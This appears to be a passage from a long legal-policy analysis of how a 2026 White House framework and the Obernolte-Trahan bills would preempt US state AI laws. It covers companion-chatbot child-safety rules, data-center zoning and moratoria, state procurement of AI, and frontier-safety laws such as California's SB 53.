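An operator that had to retrain its model to follow Washington's manipulation rules might also argue that the rules regulate AI development. But the state requires only "reasonable measures", and an operator may be able to comply by changing the chatbot's instructions or filtering its replies. Kilpatrick does not go through the laws rule by rule, so these conclusions come from applying the framework's wording to the statutes.

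### The proposed federal duties

The framework would give children some federal protection. The White House asks Congress to require "commercially reasonable" age checks that protect privacy, such as a parent's statement of a child's age. AI services that minors are likely to use would need features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to manage their children's privacy, screen time, accounts and access to content. Congress would also confirm that existing child-privacy protections apply to AI, which Kraus takes to mean mainly the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

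Kraus infers that AI services would check whether users were over 18 and offer parental controls for those who weren't. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told The Daily Signal that app stores could check users' ages so that parents could approve the apps their children use. He thought the account controls were potentially even more important.

Suppose a 14-year-old in Seattle uses a companion chatbot in 2027. Under Washington's law, if the operator knows her age, the chatbot must remind her every hour that it isn't human, must not plead with her to stay when she tries to leave, and must refer her to a crisis service if she mentions hurting herself. Under the framework's proposals, the app would probably have to ask her parents to confirm her age and let them set a time limit. It would also need a feature to reduce the risk of self-harm, which could well be the same crisis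 referral. But the White House does not propose hourly reminders or a rule against emotional pressure, so she could lose both protections if Congress preempted Washington's law without adding them.

Child-safety advocates doubt that parental controls would make up for this. The Daily Signal reports that an internal Meta study found parental supervision had minimal effect on children's social media use, and that TikTok acknowledged in a document that families don't use such controls. Both concern social media, but there is no obvious reason why parents would be more diligent about chatbots.

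A federal age check could also make California's law more effective, provided that Congress does not preempt that law. California's rules for minors apply only when an operator knows a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to ask. If federal law required them to check, the state rules would cover many more teenagers.

The framework does not specify whether states could exceed the federal duties. Senator Blackburn's draft bill would let states give minors more protection than federal law does. The House's 2026 child-safety package takes a similar approach, according to The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026). If Congress instead let companies choose among several safety features, an operator could argue that a state rule requiring a particular feature obstructed that choice, as Honda argued about airbags in *Geier*.

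### "Open-ended liability" and the Tennessee bill

The White House also warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. Carson reads this as opposition to the "duty of care" in the proposed Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable measures against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. Kraus finds the warning rather ambiguous and thinks it could apply to many child-safety proposals.

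The warning is about what Congress should put in federal law and includes no call to preempt state lawsuits. But it suggests that a federal chatbot law would not let families sue as the California, Washington and Oregon laws do. If Congress preempted those state laws, families would lose the right to sue under them but could still bring ordinary negligence claims, which require more proof and offer no fixed minimum payment.

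Whether such liability is open-ended depends on how courts count violations. Suppose an Oregon operator fails to remind 2,000 teenagers to take a break, ten times each. If every missed reminder were a violation, the operator would owe $20 million, at $1,000 per violation. But each teenager would first have to show a loss or injury, which a missed reminder may not cause. Washington's ban on "excessive praise" is a better example of an ambiguous standard, because an operator cannot easily tell how much praise is too much.

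Within three days of the White House's warning, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, used it to argue against Tennessee's SB 2171. The bill, introduced by Republican Senator Ken Yager, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children. In written testimony, NetChoice (2026) argued that the risk-plan requirements regulated AI development and that the child-safety requirements burdened lawful conversations. It also argued that the carve-out did not cover the child-safety requirements, because they were "AI-specific mandates" and not laws of general applicability.

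Only Tennessee's attorney general could have enforced the bill, so NetChoice's point about liability is less obvious. NetChoice argued that a published plan would help families who sued under existing law. If a child came to harm, the family's lawyers could show the court what the company had promised to prevent and how it had failed, so the company would have "effectively written the plaintiff's complaint for them". Lawyers could use the plans this way, but that would not create a new kind of liability. A family would still have to prove that the company's carelessness had caused the harm. If using a plan as evidence counted as open-ended liability, so would almost any duty to publish a safety policy.

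The White House was more accommodating than NetChoice. On April 7, Yager told a committee that he had amended the bill at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company merely for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Nebraska legislators also narrowed a bill to chatbots after hearing from the White House.

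In StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*, Andrew Doris of the nonprofit Secure AI Project says the Tennessee bill fits the administration's carve-outs because it focuses on child safety and transparency and sets no rules for how companies build models. The amended version covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users and $25 million in annual revenue. The House passed its version in April, but the Senate had taken only the first procedural step, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

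MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes these interventions as a pattern in which the administration opposes California-style rules for AI labs but lets states protect children from companion chatbots. The Utah bill that the White House opposed earlier in the year is a partial exception. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required child-safety plans, but also whistleblower protections and plans for cybersecurity threats. The White House could have asked Utah to keep only the children's provisions, as it later asked Tennessee to do, but it opposed the whole bill.

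## Data-center siting and state governments' own use of AI

The other two carve-outs in Section VII do not mention general applicability, so a state law that specifically targets AI can still qualify if it concerns where AI infrastructure is located or how the state itself uses AI. Few lawyers have applied these carve-outs to particular laws, so the conclusions below are based on the framework's wording unless they are attributed to a named firm or author.

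### What "determine the placement" covers

The White House asks Congress not to preempt "State zoning laws, including state authorities, to determine the placement of AI infrastructure". A zoning law divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each, so a county that allows data centers in its industrial district but not beside a school is determining their placement.

Cities and counties do most zoning under powers their states give them, but the framework mentions only state laws. Cooley still reads the carve-out as "explicitly guarding state and local efforts". The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes it as covering "zoning and siting authority", which would include a state board that approves sites.

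The framework's carve-out is only about the location of data centers, and Kraus thinks its words "determine the placement" cover only a "relatively narrow category of land-use restrictions". The executive order's exclusion was broader. It applied to data centers as a subject, so it would have included laws on their water, noise and electricity.

ION Analytics (2026) counted 30 data-center laws enacted in 16 states that year by mid-June, nine of them in Virginia. The main trends were rules on energy and water costs, cuts to financial incentives, and threats of construction moratoria.

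A data-center law that falls outside the carve-out is not automatically preempted. The White House wants Congress to preempt "state AI laws", and many data-center laws apply equally to data centers that store bank records or films. But Kraus warns that the White House might claim these laws regulate AI development. A lab can't train a frontier model without a data center, so a law that delays the center or makes it more expensive limits what the lab can train. If a court accepted this argument, the size of the burden would not matter, because the ban on state regulation of AI development is not limited to laws that "unduly" burden it.

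The argument is too broad, because it would apply equally to the building code, the property tax and overtime pay for electricians. It is also hard to reconcile with Kraus's own reading of "development" as the process of creating a model. A state law that restricted only data centers used to train AI would be much more likely to be preempted than one that set a limit in megawatts.

Congress has overridden local siting decisions before. For example, a company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can generally build it despite local zoning. Bracewell (2026) relays a Bloomberg Law report that the federal government could try something similar against local data-center bans. A bill that followed the framework could not override local zoning. However, Kraus points out that the administration could avoid state restrictions without preemption by putting data centers on federal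 land.

### New York's pause on permits

Local moratoria adopted as zoning measures are the safest of the current restrictions from preemption. More than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered data-center moratoria by July 2026, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). At least 14 states had considered a statewide moratorium or something similar, and Maine's legislature passed one, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed.

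New York's pause on data-center permits is the first to take effect, and it is an executive order rather than a zoning law. On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centers that use or can use at least 50 megawatts. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. Hochul's office expects the study to take up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. As of May, companies wanted to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

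The order does not affect local permits. Suppose two companies each plan a 60-megawatt data center. One project would fill in a wetland and needs a state permit, so it has to wait. The other would reuse a factory site and needs only the town's approval, so it may be able to go ahead.

New York could argue that steering construction away from wetlands determines placement, and that the carve-out's odd phrase "including state authorities" covers its environmental department. A developer would reply that the order halts every project that lacks a certain kind of permit, wherever it is, and leaves the town to decide what gets built where.

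In a 1987 case about a company mining limestone in a national forest in California, the Supreme Court distinguished zoning from environmental rules. It wrote that land-use planning "chooses particular uses for the land", whereas environmental regulation limits the damage however the land is used. Under that distinction, an ordinary wetlands permit is not zoning. A blanket pause is harder to classify, but it looks more like zoning than the permits it suspends do, because it forbids one use of land for a while and sets no limit on damage.

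Even if the carve-out did not apply, a statute against state AI laws would fit the order poorly, because the order defines a data center by its servers and electricity use, not by AI. But the order exempts centers used mainly for research or education, including the state's own Empire AI consortium, and a company might cite that exemption as evidence that New York was targeting commercial AI. President Trump has criticized the order as bad for the economy, according to Jones Day. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether a New York governor can suspend permits this way, so the order could also be invalidated for reasons unrelated to federal law.

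New York's legislature passed a broader bill on June 4, and it was still awaiting Hochul's signature in early November, according to NY Renews' advocacy page *Gov Hochul* (2026). The bill combines a one-year moratorium with a separate class of electricity service for large data centers, renewable-energy goals and protections for host communities. DLA Piper reports that its definition of a data center starts at 1 megawatt and that some of its duties start at 5 or 20 megawatts. If Hochul signed it, a court could treat the moratorium as a rule about placement, but would be unlikely to treat the energy and labor duties that way, since they apply to a center wherever it is located.

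### Electricity rates and water reports

New Jersey requires electric utilities by law to write special rules for certain data centers so that the centers do not raise other customers' bills. A utility might, for example, spend $300 million on lines and a substation for one center that closes after five years. If the utility had a million other customers and recovered nothing from the center, each of them would owe $300 for equipment nobody needs.

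The zoning carve-out does not protect a rate rule, because a rate rule does not govern where a data center is built. But preempting such a rule would undercut the framework's request that Congress keep data centers from raising households' electricity bills. Kraus reports that the administration wants Congress to write into law a pledge that seven technology companies have already made. According to Cooley, the pledge commits companies to supply or buy their own power and pay for grid upgrades. If Congress enacted it, the survival of New Jersey's law would depend on whether the federal rule allowed states to set stricter requirements.

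Companies can also challenge these laws under existing law. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts that they will challenge special electricity rates under the Equal Protection Clause, the dormant Commerce Clause and the Federal Power Act, which gives the federal government control of wholesale electricity sales.

Pennsylvania passed a law in July 2026 requiring data centers to report their energy and water use. The law doesn't regulate where data centers are built, though a town might well want the figures before approving another one. The stronger argument against preempting it is that the figures are easy to report and reveal little about how anyone builds a model.

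Both states' laws would probably have fallen under the 2025 House moratorium, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action. The House defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that operates using AI. The moratorium exempted zoning and permitting rules meant to make AI easier to adopt, but not those that hindered AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned at the time that states would lose control over the "permitting, construction and operation of data centers".

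The group overstates its case when it argues that the House's reference to licensing, zoning and procurement makes sense only for data centers, because a state can also license or buy software. There would have been a real dispute over whether a data center "operates using AI". The framework would settle that dispute in the states' favor for zoning but leave it open for rates and reports.

### Rules for a state's own agencies

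The last carve-out protects "requirements governing a state's own use of AI", whether the state buys the AI or uses it in services such as policing and public education. Several enacted rules fit these words easily:

- Maine's 2021 law bars most government use of facial recognition. Police may request a search when they have probable cause to connect someone to a serious crime, but a match alone does not justify an arrest.
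- Texas, in TRAIGA, requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also forbids government bodies to give people social scores, or to identify them from biometric data or scraped images without consent where that would violate their rights.
- California requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report, and to keep the first draft.
- Ohio told its public school districts to adopt policies on AI by July 2026.

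The carve-out covers only a government's own use of a technology. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, adopted separate bans on facial recognition for city departments and for private businesses open to the public. The ban on the city's own use should survive if Congress treats cities as part of the state. The ban on private use would be vulnerable to preemption, because it forbids a shop to use software to watch the door for known shoplifters, which a guard may lawfully do.

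States might keep most control over their own agencies even if a federal preemption law did not exempt them. In 1996 Congress barred states from preventing "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. Missouri still prohibited its cities from offering them, and in 2004 the Supreme Court upheld the ban. The Court would not assume that Congress meant to interfere with a state's control over its subdivisions unless the statute made that unmistakably clear. By the same reasoning, a general ban on state AI laws might not stop a legislature from prohibiting its police from using certain software.

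The 2025 moratorium came closer to deciding for states how they buy AI. Kraus notes that a near-final draft exempted procurement requirements only if they would "streamline" procedures in a way that "facilitates" the adoption of AI. Under that draft, a state could have kept a rule letting its agencies buy chatbots without competitive bids, but might have lost one requiring them to test a chatbot for errors before buying it. The White House framework would let states keep both kinds of rule.

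### When the state is a customer

California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to raise the standards and safeguards in their purchases of AI, which Proskauer cites as evidence that not every state was waiting for the federal government to act. Because the order governs what the state buys, it falls squarely within the carve-out for states' own use of AI.

But a buyer's conditions can change how the seller works, as Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition already does. A government agency that uses a facial-recognition service must require the company to allow independent testing of the service. If the tests show that it performs unfairly on some groups, the company has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce the problem, which could mean retraining the model.

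Suppose a state wants a chatbot for its unemployment office and requires bidders to supply their safety-test results, a description of their training data and an outside evaluation of each major update. A lab that sells one model to all its customers would have to do this testing on the model they all use. The state's requirement would then fall under both the carve-out for state procurement and the ban on state regulation of AI development, and Section VII does not specify which takes priority.

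The state's best argument against preemption is that it is acting as a buyer or seller rather than a regulator. Under the market-participant doctrine, courts treat such a state like any other customer or business, free to choose whom it deals with and on what terms. The doctrine began in Commerce Clause cases, but the Supreme Court applies a version of it to preemption. The Court generally assumes that a federal law against state regulation doesn't apply to a state's own purchases unless Congress indicates otherwise.

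Two cases about labor law, a field in which federal law leaves states little room, show how far a state can go in setting conditions on its own purchases. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require every contractor on the cleanup of Boston Harbor to accept an agreement with the unions. The condition applied only to that job, and a private owner might have wanted the same agreement to avoid strikes. In 1986 the Court had struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. Wisconsin was using its budget to punish conduct unrelated to what it bought, rather than to get better goods.

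The form of the penalty also matters. In 2013 the Court held that the Port of Los Angeles was regulating when it used contracts to impose parking and signage rules on trucking companies, because criminal penalties backed the arrangement.

Applied to the unemployment office, these cases suggest the following:

| Condition | Closest precedent | Buying or regulating? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply test results and data descriptions for the chatbot on offer | Boston Harbor | Buying |
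| Correct errors in that chatbot, even if this means retraining it | Boston Harbor | Probably buying |
| Follow a state-approved safety plan for every model the company makes | Wisconsin | Probably regulating |
| Pay a state fine, and not just lose the contract, for breaking the plan | Port of Los Angeles | Regulating |

The developer's strongest reply concerns the first two conditions. A builder in Boston could accept different terms on other projects, but a lab may not be able to maintain a separate model for one state's unemployment office. A demand from a buyer as large as California could therefore change the product nationwide, which is the White House's reason for barring states from regulating AI development. But large private customers also change products, and people don't consider a bank a regulator because it insists on seeing a vendor's security audit.

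A state that lost a law like SB 53 could therefore use its contracts to request much the same safety documents from labs that wanted to sell to it, at least for the models it was buying. It could not use this method with labs that sold it nothing, and it would learn little about models that labs kept for internal use.

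## Preemption clauses drafted in Congress

Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, have written two bills that would preempt state AI laws. They released a broad discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Each preemption clause names the subject that states could no longer regulate, rather than using the framework's test of undue burden. Both bills would also impose new federal duties on developers.

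### The June draft and model development

The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states and cities from enforcing any existing or new law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It covers every model, from a local start-up's X-ray model to OpenAI's largest.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft includes only one of the three prohibitions in Section VII of the framework, the one on development. It omits the protection for lawful uses of AI and the protection against penalties for other people's crimes. The draft uses the words "unduly burden" only where it requires Congress's auditors to look for federal energy and infrastructure rules that burden AI.

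The draft has a savings clause with three parts. The first exempts laws of general applicability from preemption and preserves common-law remedies, so families could still sue developers for negligence. The second exempts laws on anything that happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the offering and use of products built on it. The third preserves the powers that the draft gives to state officials.

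Under the draft, preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. During that time, a state could not regulate development even by passing a stricter version of a federal rule. Afterward, a law like California's SB 53 would presumably become enforceable again if the state had not repealed it.

Obernolte and Trahan define "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, such as setting training objectives, training the model, changing its weights and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to release. The White House does not define the term, but Kraus thought the White House probably meant something similar.

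The definition settles several disputes about the framework. A state could not require a developer to audit its training data for bias before release, but New York City could keep its audit rule for hiring tools, which governs what employers do with a finished product. Companion-chatbot laws would mostly remain in force for the same reason, even though they single out AI, so the draft would leave in place many of the laws that Kilpatrick expects the framework to preempt. These conclusions follow from the draft's wording, and no lawyer quoted here has applied it to these laws.

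California's AB 2013, on training data, is harder to classify because it concerns development but applies at release. California has the better argument that the law would survive, since the draft exempts laws on "offering" AI systems.

The definitions work less well for models that keep learning. The draft defines a model as a set of weights, and anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version. If a bank's agent updates its weights every night, a literal reading of the draft makes each update a new model, and a state rule requiring the bank to test it would regulate development. The state would reply that its rule applies to an agent the bank deployed months ago.

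The draft defines "deploy" in two ways, and the difference also matters for the labs. In most of the draft's rules on frontier models, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The definition in the preemption section does not mention third parties. A state could therefore argue that a lab has deployed a model once its own engineers start using it, and that state rules on internal use survive preemption. The drafters may not have intended this.

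DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause "could preempt" several state laws on developers, including three on frontier developers. The draft's wording would probably preempt the safety plans required by California's SB 53, since these deal largely with work done before release, but the state could keep the law's incident reports for models already in use. Kraus expected the framework to split SB 53 in much the same way.

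Some advocacy groups criticized the draft immediately. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The title overstates the draft's effect, because most state laws protecting those groups govern products in use, and the draft would spare them. But a state could not inspect a model before release for the effects of abusive images in its training data, the kind of rule Carson wanted states to be able to adopt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different complaint from a safety group, that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

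### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June version because it would have stopped states from adopting even light transparency and evaluation rules. The group endorsed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risks that the bill addresses.

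The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety policies and test results;
- audits and other outside checks on how developers manage those risks;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors meant the clause to preempt. Illinois passed its frontier-safety bill shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

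The bill exempts four kinds of state law from preemption. States could keep generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". They could regulate businesses and people that use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. They could also protect minors from harm caused by AI systems and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

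The bill's exception for minors resolves the dispute over the framework's phrase "particular laws to protect children". It covers laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from AI, so Washington State could keep its chatbot rules without showing that they are generally applicable. The bill's examples include self-harm content, age verification and parental controls.

These exceptions matter less than they would in a broader bill, because most state AI laws fall outside the bill's three subjects. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, for example, concerns credit, jobs and housing, not catastrophic risk. Zoning laws also fall outside the three subjects, which may be why the bill has no zoning exception.

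| | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | AI development; also undue burdens on lawful use and penalties for others' crimes | Development of any AI model | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports |
| General laws | Spared | Spared, with common-law remedies | Spared if they do not target AI developers |
| AI-specific laws on use | Preempted if the burden is undue | Spared | Spared if they put no duties on developers over training or release |
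| AI-specific laws on children | Disputed | Spared if they govern deployed products | Spared |
| Duration | Not stated | Three years | No expiry date |
| Floor or ceiling | Apparently a ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling |

### Where the narrower bill goes further

The FRONTIER Act is narrower overall, but it would preempt some rules that the June draft would spare, most clearly those on incident reporting. California could still require a report under the June draft when a released model caused an accident, but the FRONTIER Act would preempt that requirement for both released and unreleased models.

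| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publishing a safety plan | Probably preempted | Preempted |
| SB 53: incident reports on released models | Probably spared | Preempted |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Unclear | Spared |
| RAISE Act: registration | Preempted at least for developing a model | Probably preempted |
| AB 2013: training-data documentation | Probably spared | Mostly spared |
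| New York City: audits of hiring tools | Spared | Spared |
| Texas: ban on building AI meant to discriminate | Probably preempted | Spared |

Except for the SB 53 and RAISE rules that the sponsors plainly had in mind, these results come from applying each bill's wording to the statutes.

The subject of incident reports is also broader than its title, "Frontier AI incident reporting", because it includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring a frontier model or a catastrophe. If a state required companies that build diagnostic software to report every missed tumor, they could argue that the federal bill preempted that requirement, even though the bill would impose no such duty on them. The title would help the state, since courts sometimes use headings to interpret unclear text. California could face a similar argument over its companion-chatbot law, which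 requires operators to report how many users they refer to crisis services. The exception for minors would not clearly protect a report that also counts adults.

The word "new" could cause more litigation, which Congress could avoid by deleting it. California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because they took effect before Congress acted. A developer would answer that the bill bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that the bar on enforcement would mean little if existing laws were exempt. Trahan's summary supports the developer by naming SB 53 as a target, but courts differ on how much weight such documents deserve. "New" might also mean additional to the federal duties, which would let a state copy the federal rules and enforce its own version.

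A bigger gap is that the three subjects cover disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but not how safe a model must be. Read literally, the bill would preempt a state requirement to publish a safety plan but not a much stricter ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass deaths. For the same reason, the New York bill setting minimum standards for safety plans might partly escape preemption, but the one requiring yearly outside verification would be preempted.

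A developer could still challenge such a ban through conflict preemption. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a detailed procedure for stopping dangerous models, and the developer could argue that the state ban obstructed that procedure, much as Honda did in the airbag case. Congress could make the outcome clearer by stating whether states may set their own safety standards.

The revised savings clause no longer mentions common-law remedies. That omission could matter because the preemption clause covers any state "requirement". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the same word in the federal medical device statute includes common-law duties. Ordinary negligence suits should still be safe, since negligence law is generally applicable and does not target AI developers. A suit claiming that a lab had a duty to disclose its test results for catastrophic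 risks would be more open to challenge. Congress could avoid the argument by restoring the June wording.

### What developers would owe in exchange

The main federal duties resemble SB 53's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the June draft as requiring safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports, with the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines as the California law.

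The June draft's biggest addition is a requirement that large developers hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether they are following their plans and whether the plans are good enough. An auditor would judge a plan adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That would be much harder than checking whether a lab ran the tests it promised, because the auditor would have to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a deadly epidemic.

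The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Injured people could sue only for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might persuade more firms to take on the work, but it would also give them one less reason to do it carefully, leaving the threat of losing a federal license as the main check.

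The federal rule would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with double back pay if a company fired them. Unlike SB 53, it would cover contractors, but it would not protect an employee who reports a serious danger when the company has broken no law, as SB 53 does. The sponsors dropped whistleblower protection from the FRONTIER Act, which leaves California free to keep its own.

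The July bill keeps SB 53's computing threshold for frontier developers but sorts them differently. Stricter duties depend on both revenue and spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety plan, yearly compliance audit, registration |
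| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

A lab could train a frontier model and spend $2 billion on development in three years while earning only $60 million. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer, but California would not, because its revenue is far below $500 million. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan in California but not under the federal bill. The federal test seems better suited to finding risky labs, since a company can spend heavily on a dangerous model before it has anything to sell.

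Federal rules would set minimum requirements for the safety plans, whereas California lets each lab choose its own precautions. The maximum federal penalty would also be higher, at $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A lab that failed to publish a plan for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the federal rules.

Under both bills, state attorneys general could still opt in to receive certain reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. Under the June draft, a state could not sue a company over an audit violation while a federal case about the same violation was pending. California would lose much of SB 53 but could enforce a similar federal law instead.

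The July bill's strongest new power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

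This power also has limits that a lab might welcome. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under a law that expressly referred to this procedure. A developer could demand a prompt hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could also challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but until then courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

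### Gaps between preemption and federal protection

Trahan's office says the July bill matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". The two match well in subject, but less well in the dates and models they cover.

A large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its federal safety plan, but the preemption clause would take effect immediately. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its publication rule that day, while large developers would not have to publish a federal plan until March 1, 2028. Many would probably leave their existing plans online, but for that year neither California nor the federal government could penalize a large developer for withdrawing one. Congress could fix this by making preemption start when the federal duties do.

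The other mismatch concerns models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which include most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The FRONTIER Act would not require safety plans to cover these models. Yet the preemption clause refers to an "AI model", not a frontier model, so states might be unable to require disclosures about their catastrophic risks.

The gap could widen, because the federal official in charge of the thresholds could raise them but not lower them. Suppose a more efficient training method let a lab use only 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could help design a biological weapon. To cover that model by lowering the threshold to 10^25, the figure Anthropic now recommends, Congress would have to amend the statute. SB 53 currently requires yearly proposals for updating California's own definitions.

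Supporters of a light national rule could see an advantage in leaving smaller models alone, because a start-up that trained one would not have to hire lawyers to study several states' catastrophic-risk rules. This is a good argument as long as computing power is a reasonable guide to danger, but it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient.

### The framework's thin standard and a new official

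The White House wants broad preemption with few federal duties. In June, Obernolte and Trahan kept a broad ban on state laws about AI development but added federal duties for frontier developers. In July, they narrowed the ban to the subjects those duties cover.

The FRONTIER Act differs most from the framework on testing before release, which Just Security found missing from the framework. The act would require large developers to describe how they assess each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and how they use the results to decide whether to release it. A state that lost its own rules would at least have federal ones in their place.

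The bill might conflict with the White House's request not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, because it would give rulemaking power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would write the minimum rules for safety plans, license auditors and receive incident reports, which is much of what a separate regulator would do. The sponsors could argue that the bill doesn't create a new body, since the official would work in an existing department and Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

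R Street argues that without a national rule, a few states would set the rules for everyone. That argument supports even a light national rule. The airline statute is a precedent for preempting state rules without replacing them, but Congress could rely on airlines to compete for passengers. Competition for customers would do little to protect the victims of an AI-assisted attack, who might never have been the developer's customers.

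The June draft would also require employers that give notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor, describe the systems involved and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. Connecticut already has a shorter disclosure rule, which the draft would leave in force because it covers using AI, not developing it. Connecticut employers would therefore have to comply with both the federal and state rules.

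### Competing proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released on March 18, two days before the White House published its framework, would set a federal floor for the protection of minors. The July bill from Obernolte and Trahan also leaves room for state laws on minors by exempting them from preemption. But it creates no comparable federal duties, so a child in a state without a chatbot law would be better off under a federal floor.

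A Senate draft that surfaced in September includes a duty of care and a federal power to block models. A duty of care would require developers to act reasonably, while a disclosure rule mainly requires them to tell others what they do. A duty of care could therefore replace more of the protection people would lose if Congress preempted state law, but developers fear that such a general standard will lead to unpredictable lawsuits. The White House warned in its framework against "open-ended liability" in federal rules on children.

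Anthropic circulated another bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's procedure would better protect a lab from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a model that was already helping someone attack a power grid might stay available until a judge ruled.

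The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

The GUARDRAILS Act, by contrast, is meant to preserve the states' authority over AI rather than trade it for federal rules. If passed, it could not stop a later Congress from preempting state laws, because one Congress cannot bind the next, but it could restrain the executive branch in the meantime.

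### State officials' objections

State officials of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. In 2026, fifty Republican state lawmakers protested to the president about White House pressure to drop AI bills on lab risks and harm to young people.

The FRONTIER Act would meet only part of that protest. Its preemption clause would not block a Republican legislator from passing a chatbot law for teenagers, but it would block one that made a lab publish its plans for preventing a catastrophe. The White House offered Senator Yager of Tennessee a similar choice, and he narrowed his bill to chatbots. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would at least replace the preempted state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, which state attorneys general could enforce.

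Some states will still object to losing the power to act first. California had a frontier-safety law in force before Congress passed one, and the federal bill borrows much of it. If states could no longer legislate on these subjects, Congress would have fewer working examples to draw on when it updated the law. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to revisit the question, but the FRONTIER Act would block state rules until Congress voted to allow them again.

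Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI labs, views the FRONTIER Act more favorably. In a statement posted on Capitol Releases, she calls it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", though she still hopes for some changes to the text. Her group's support is unsurprising because the bill relies heavily on outside audits, but she also had concerns about the June version.

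### After the November election

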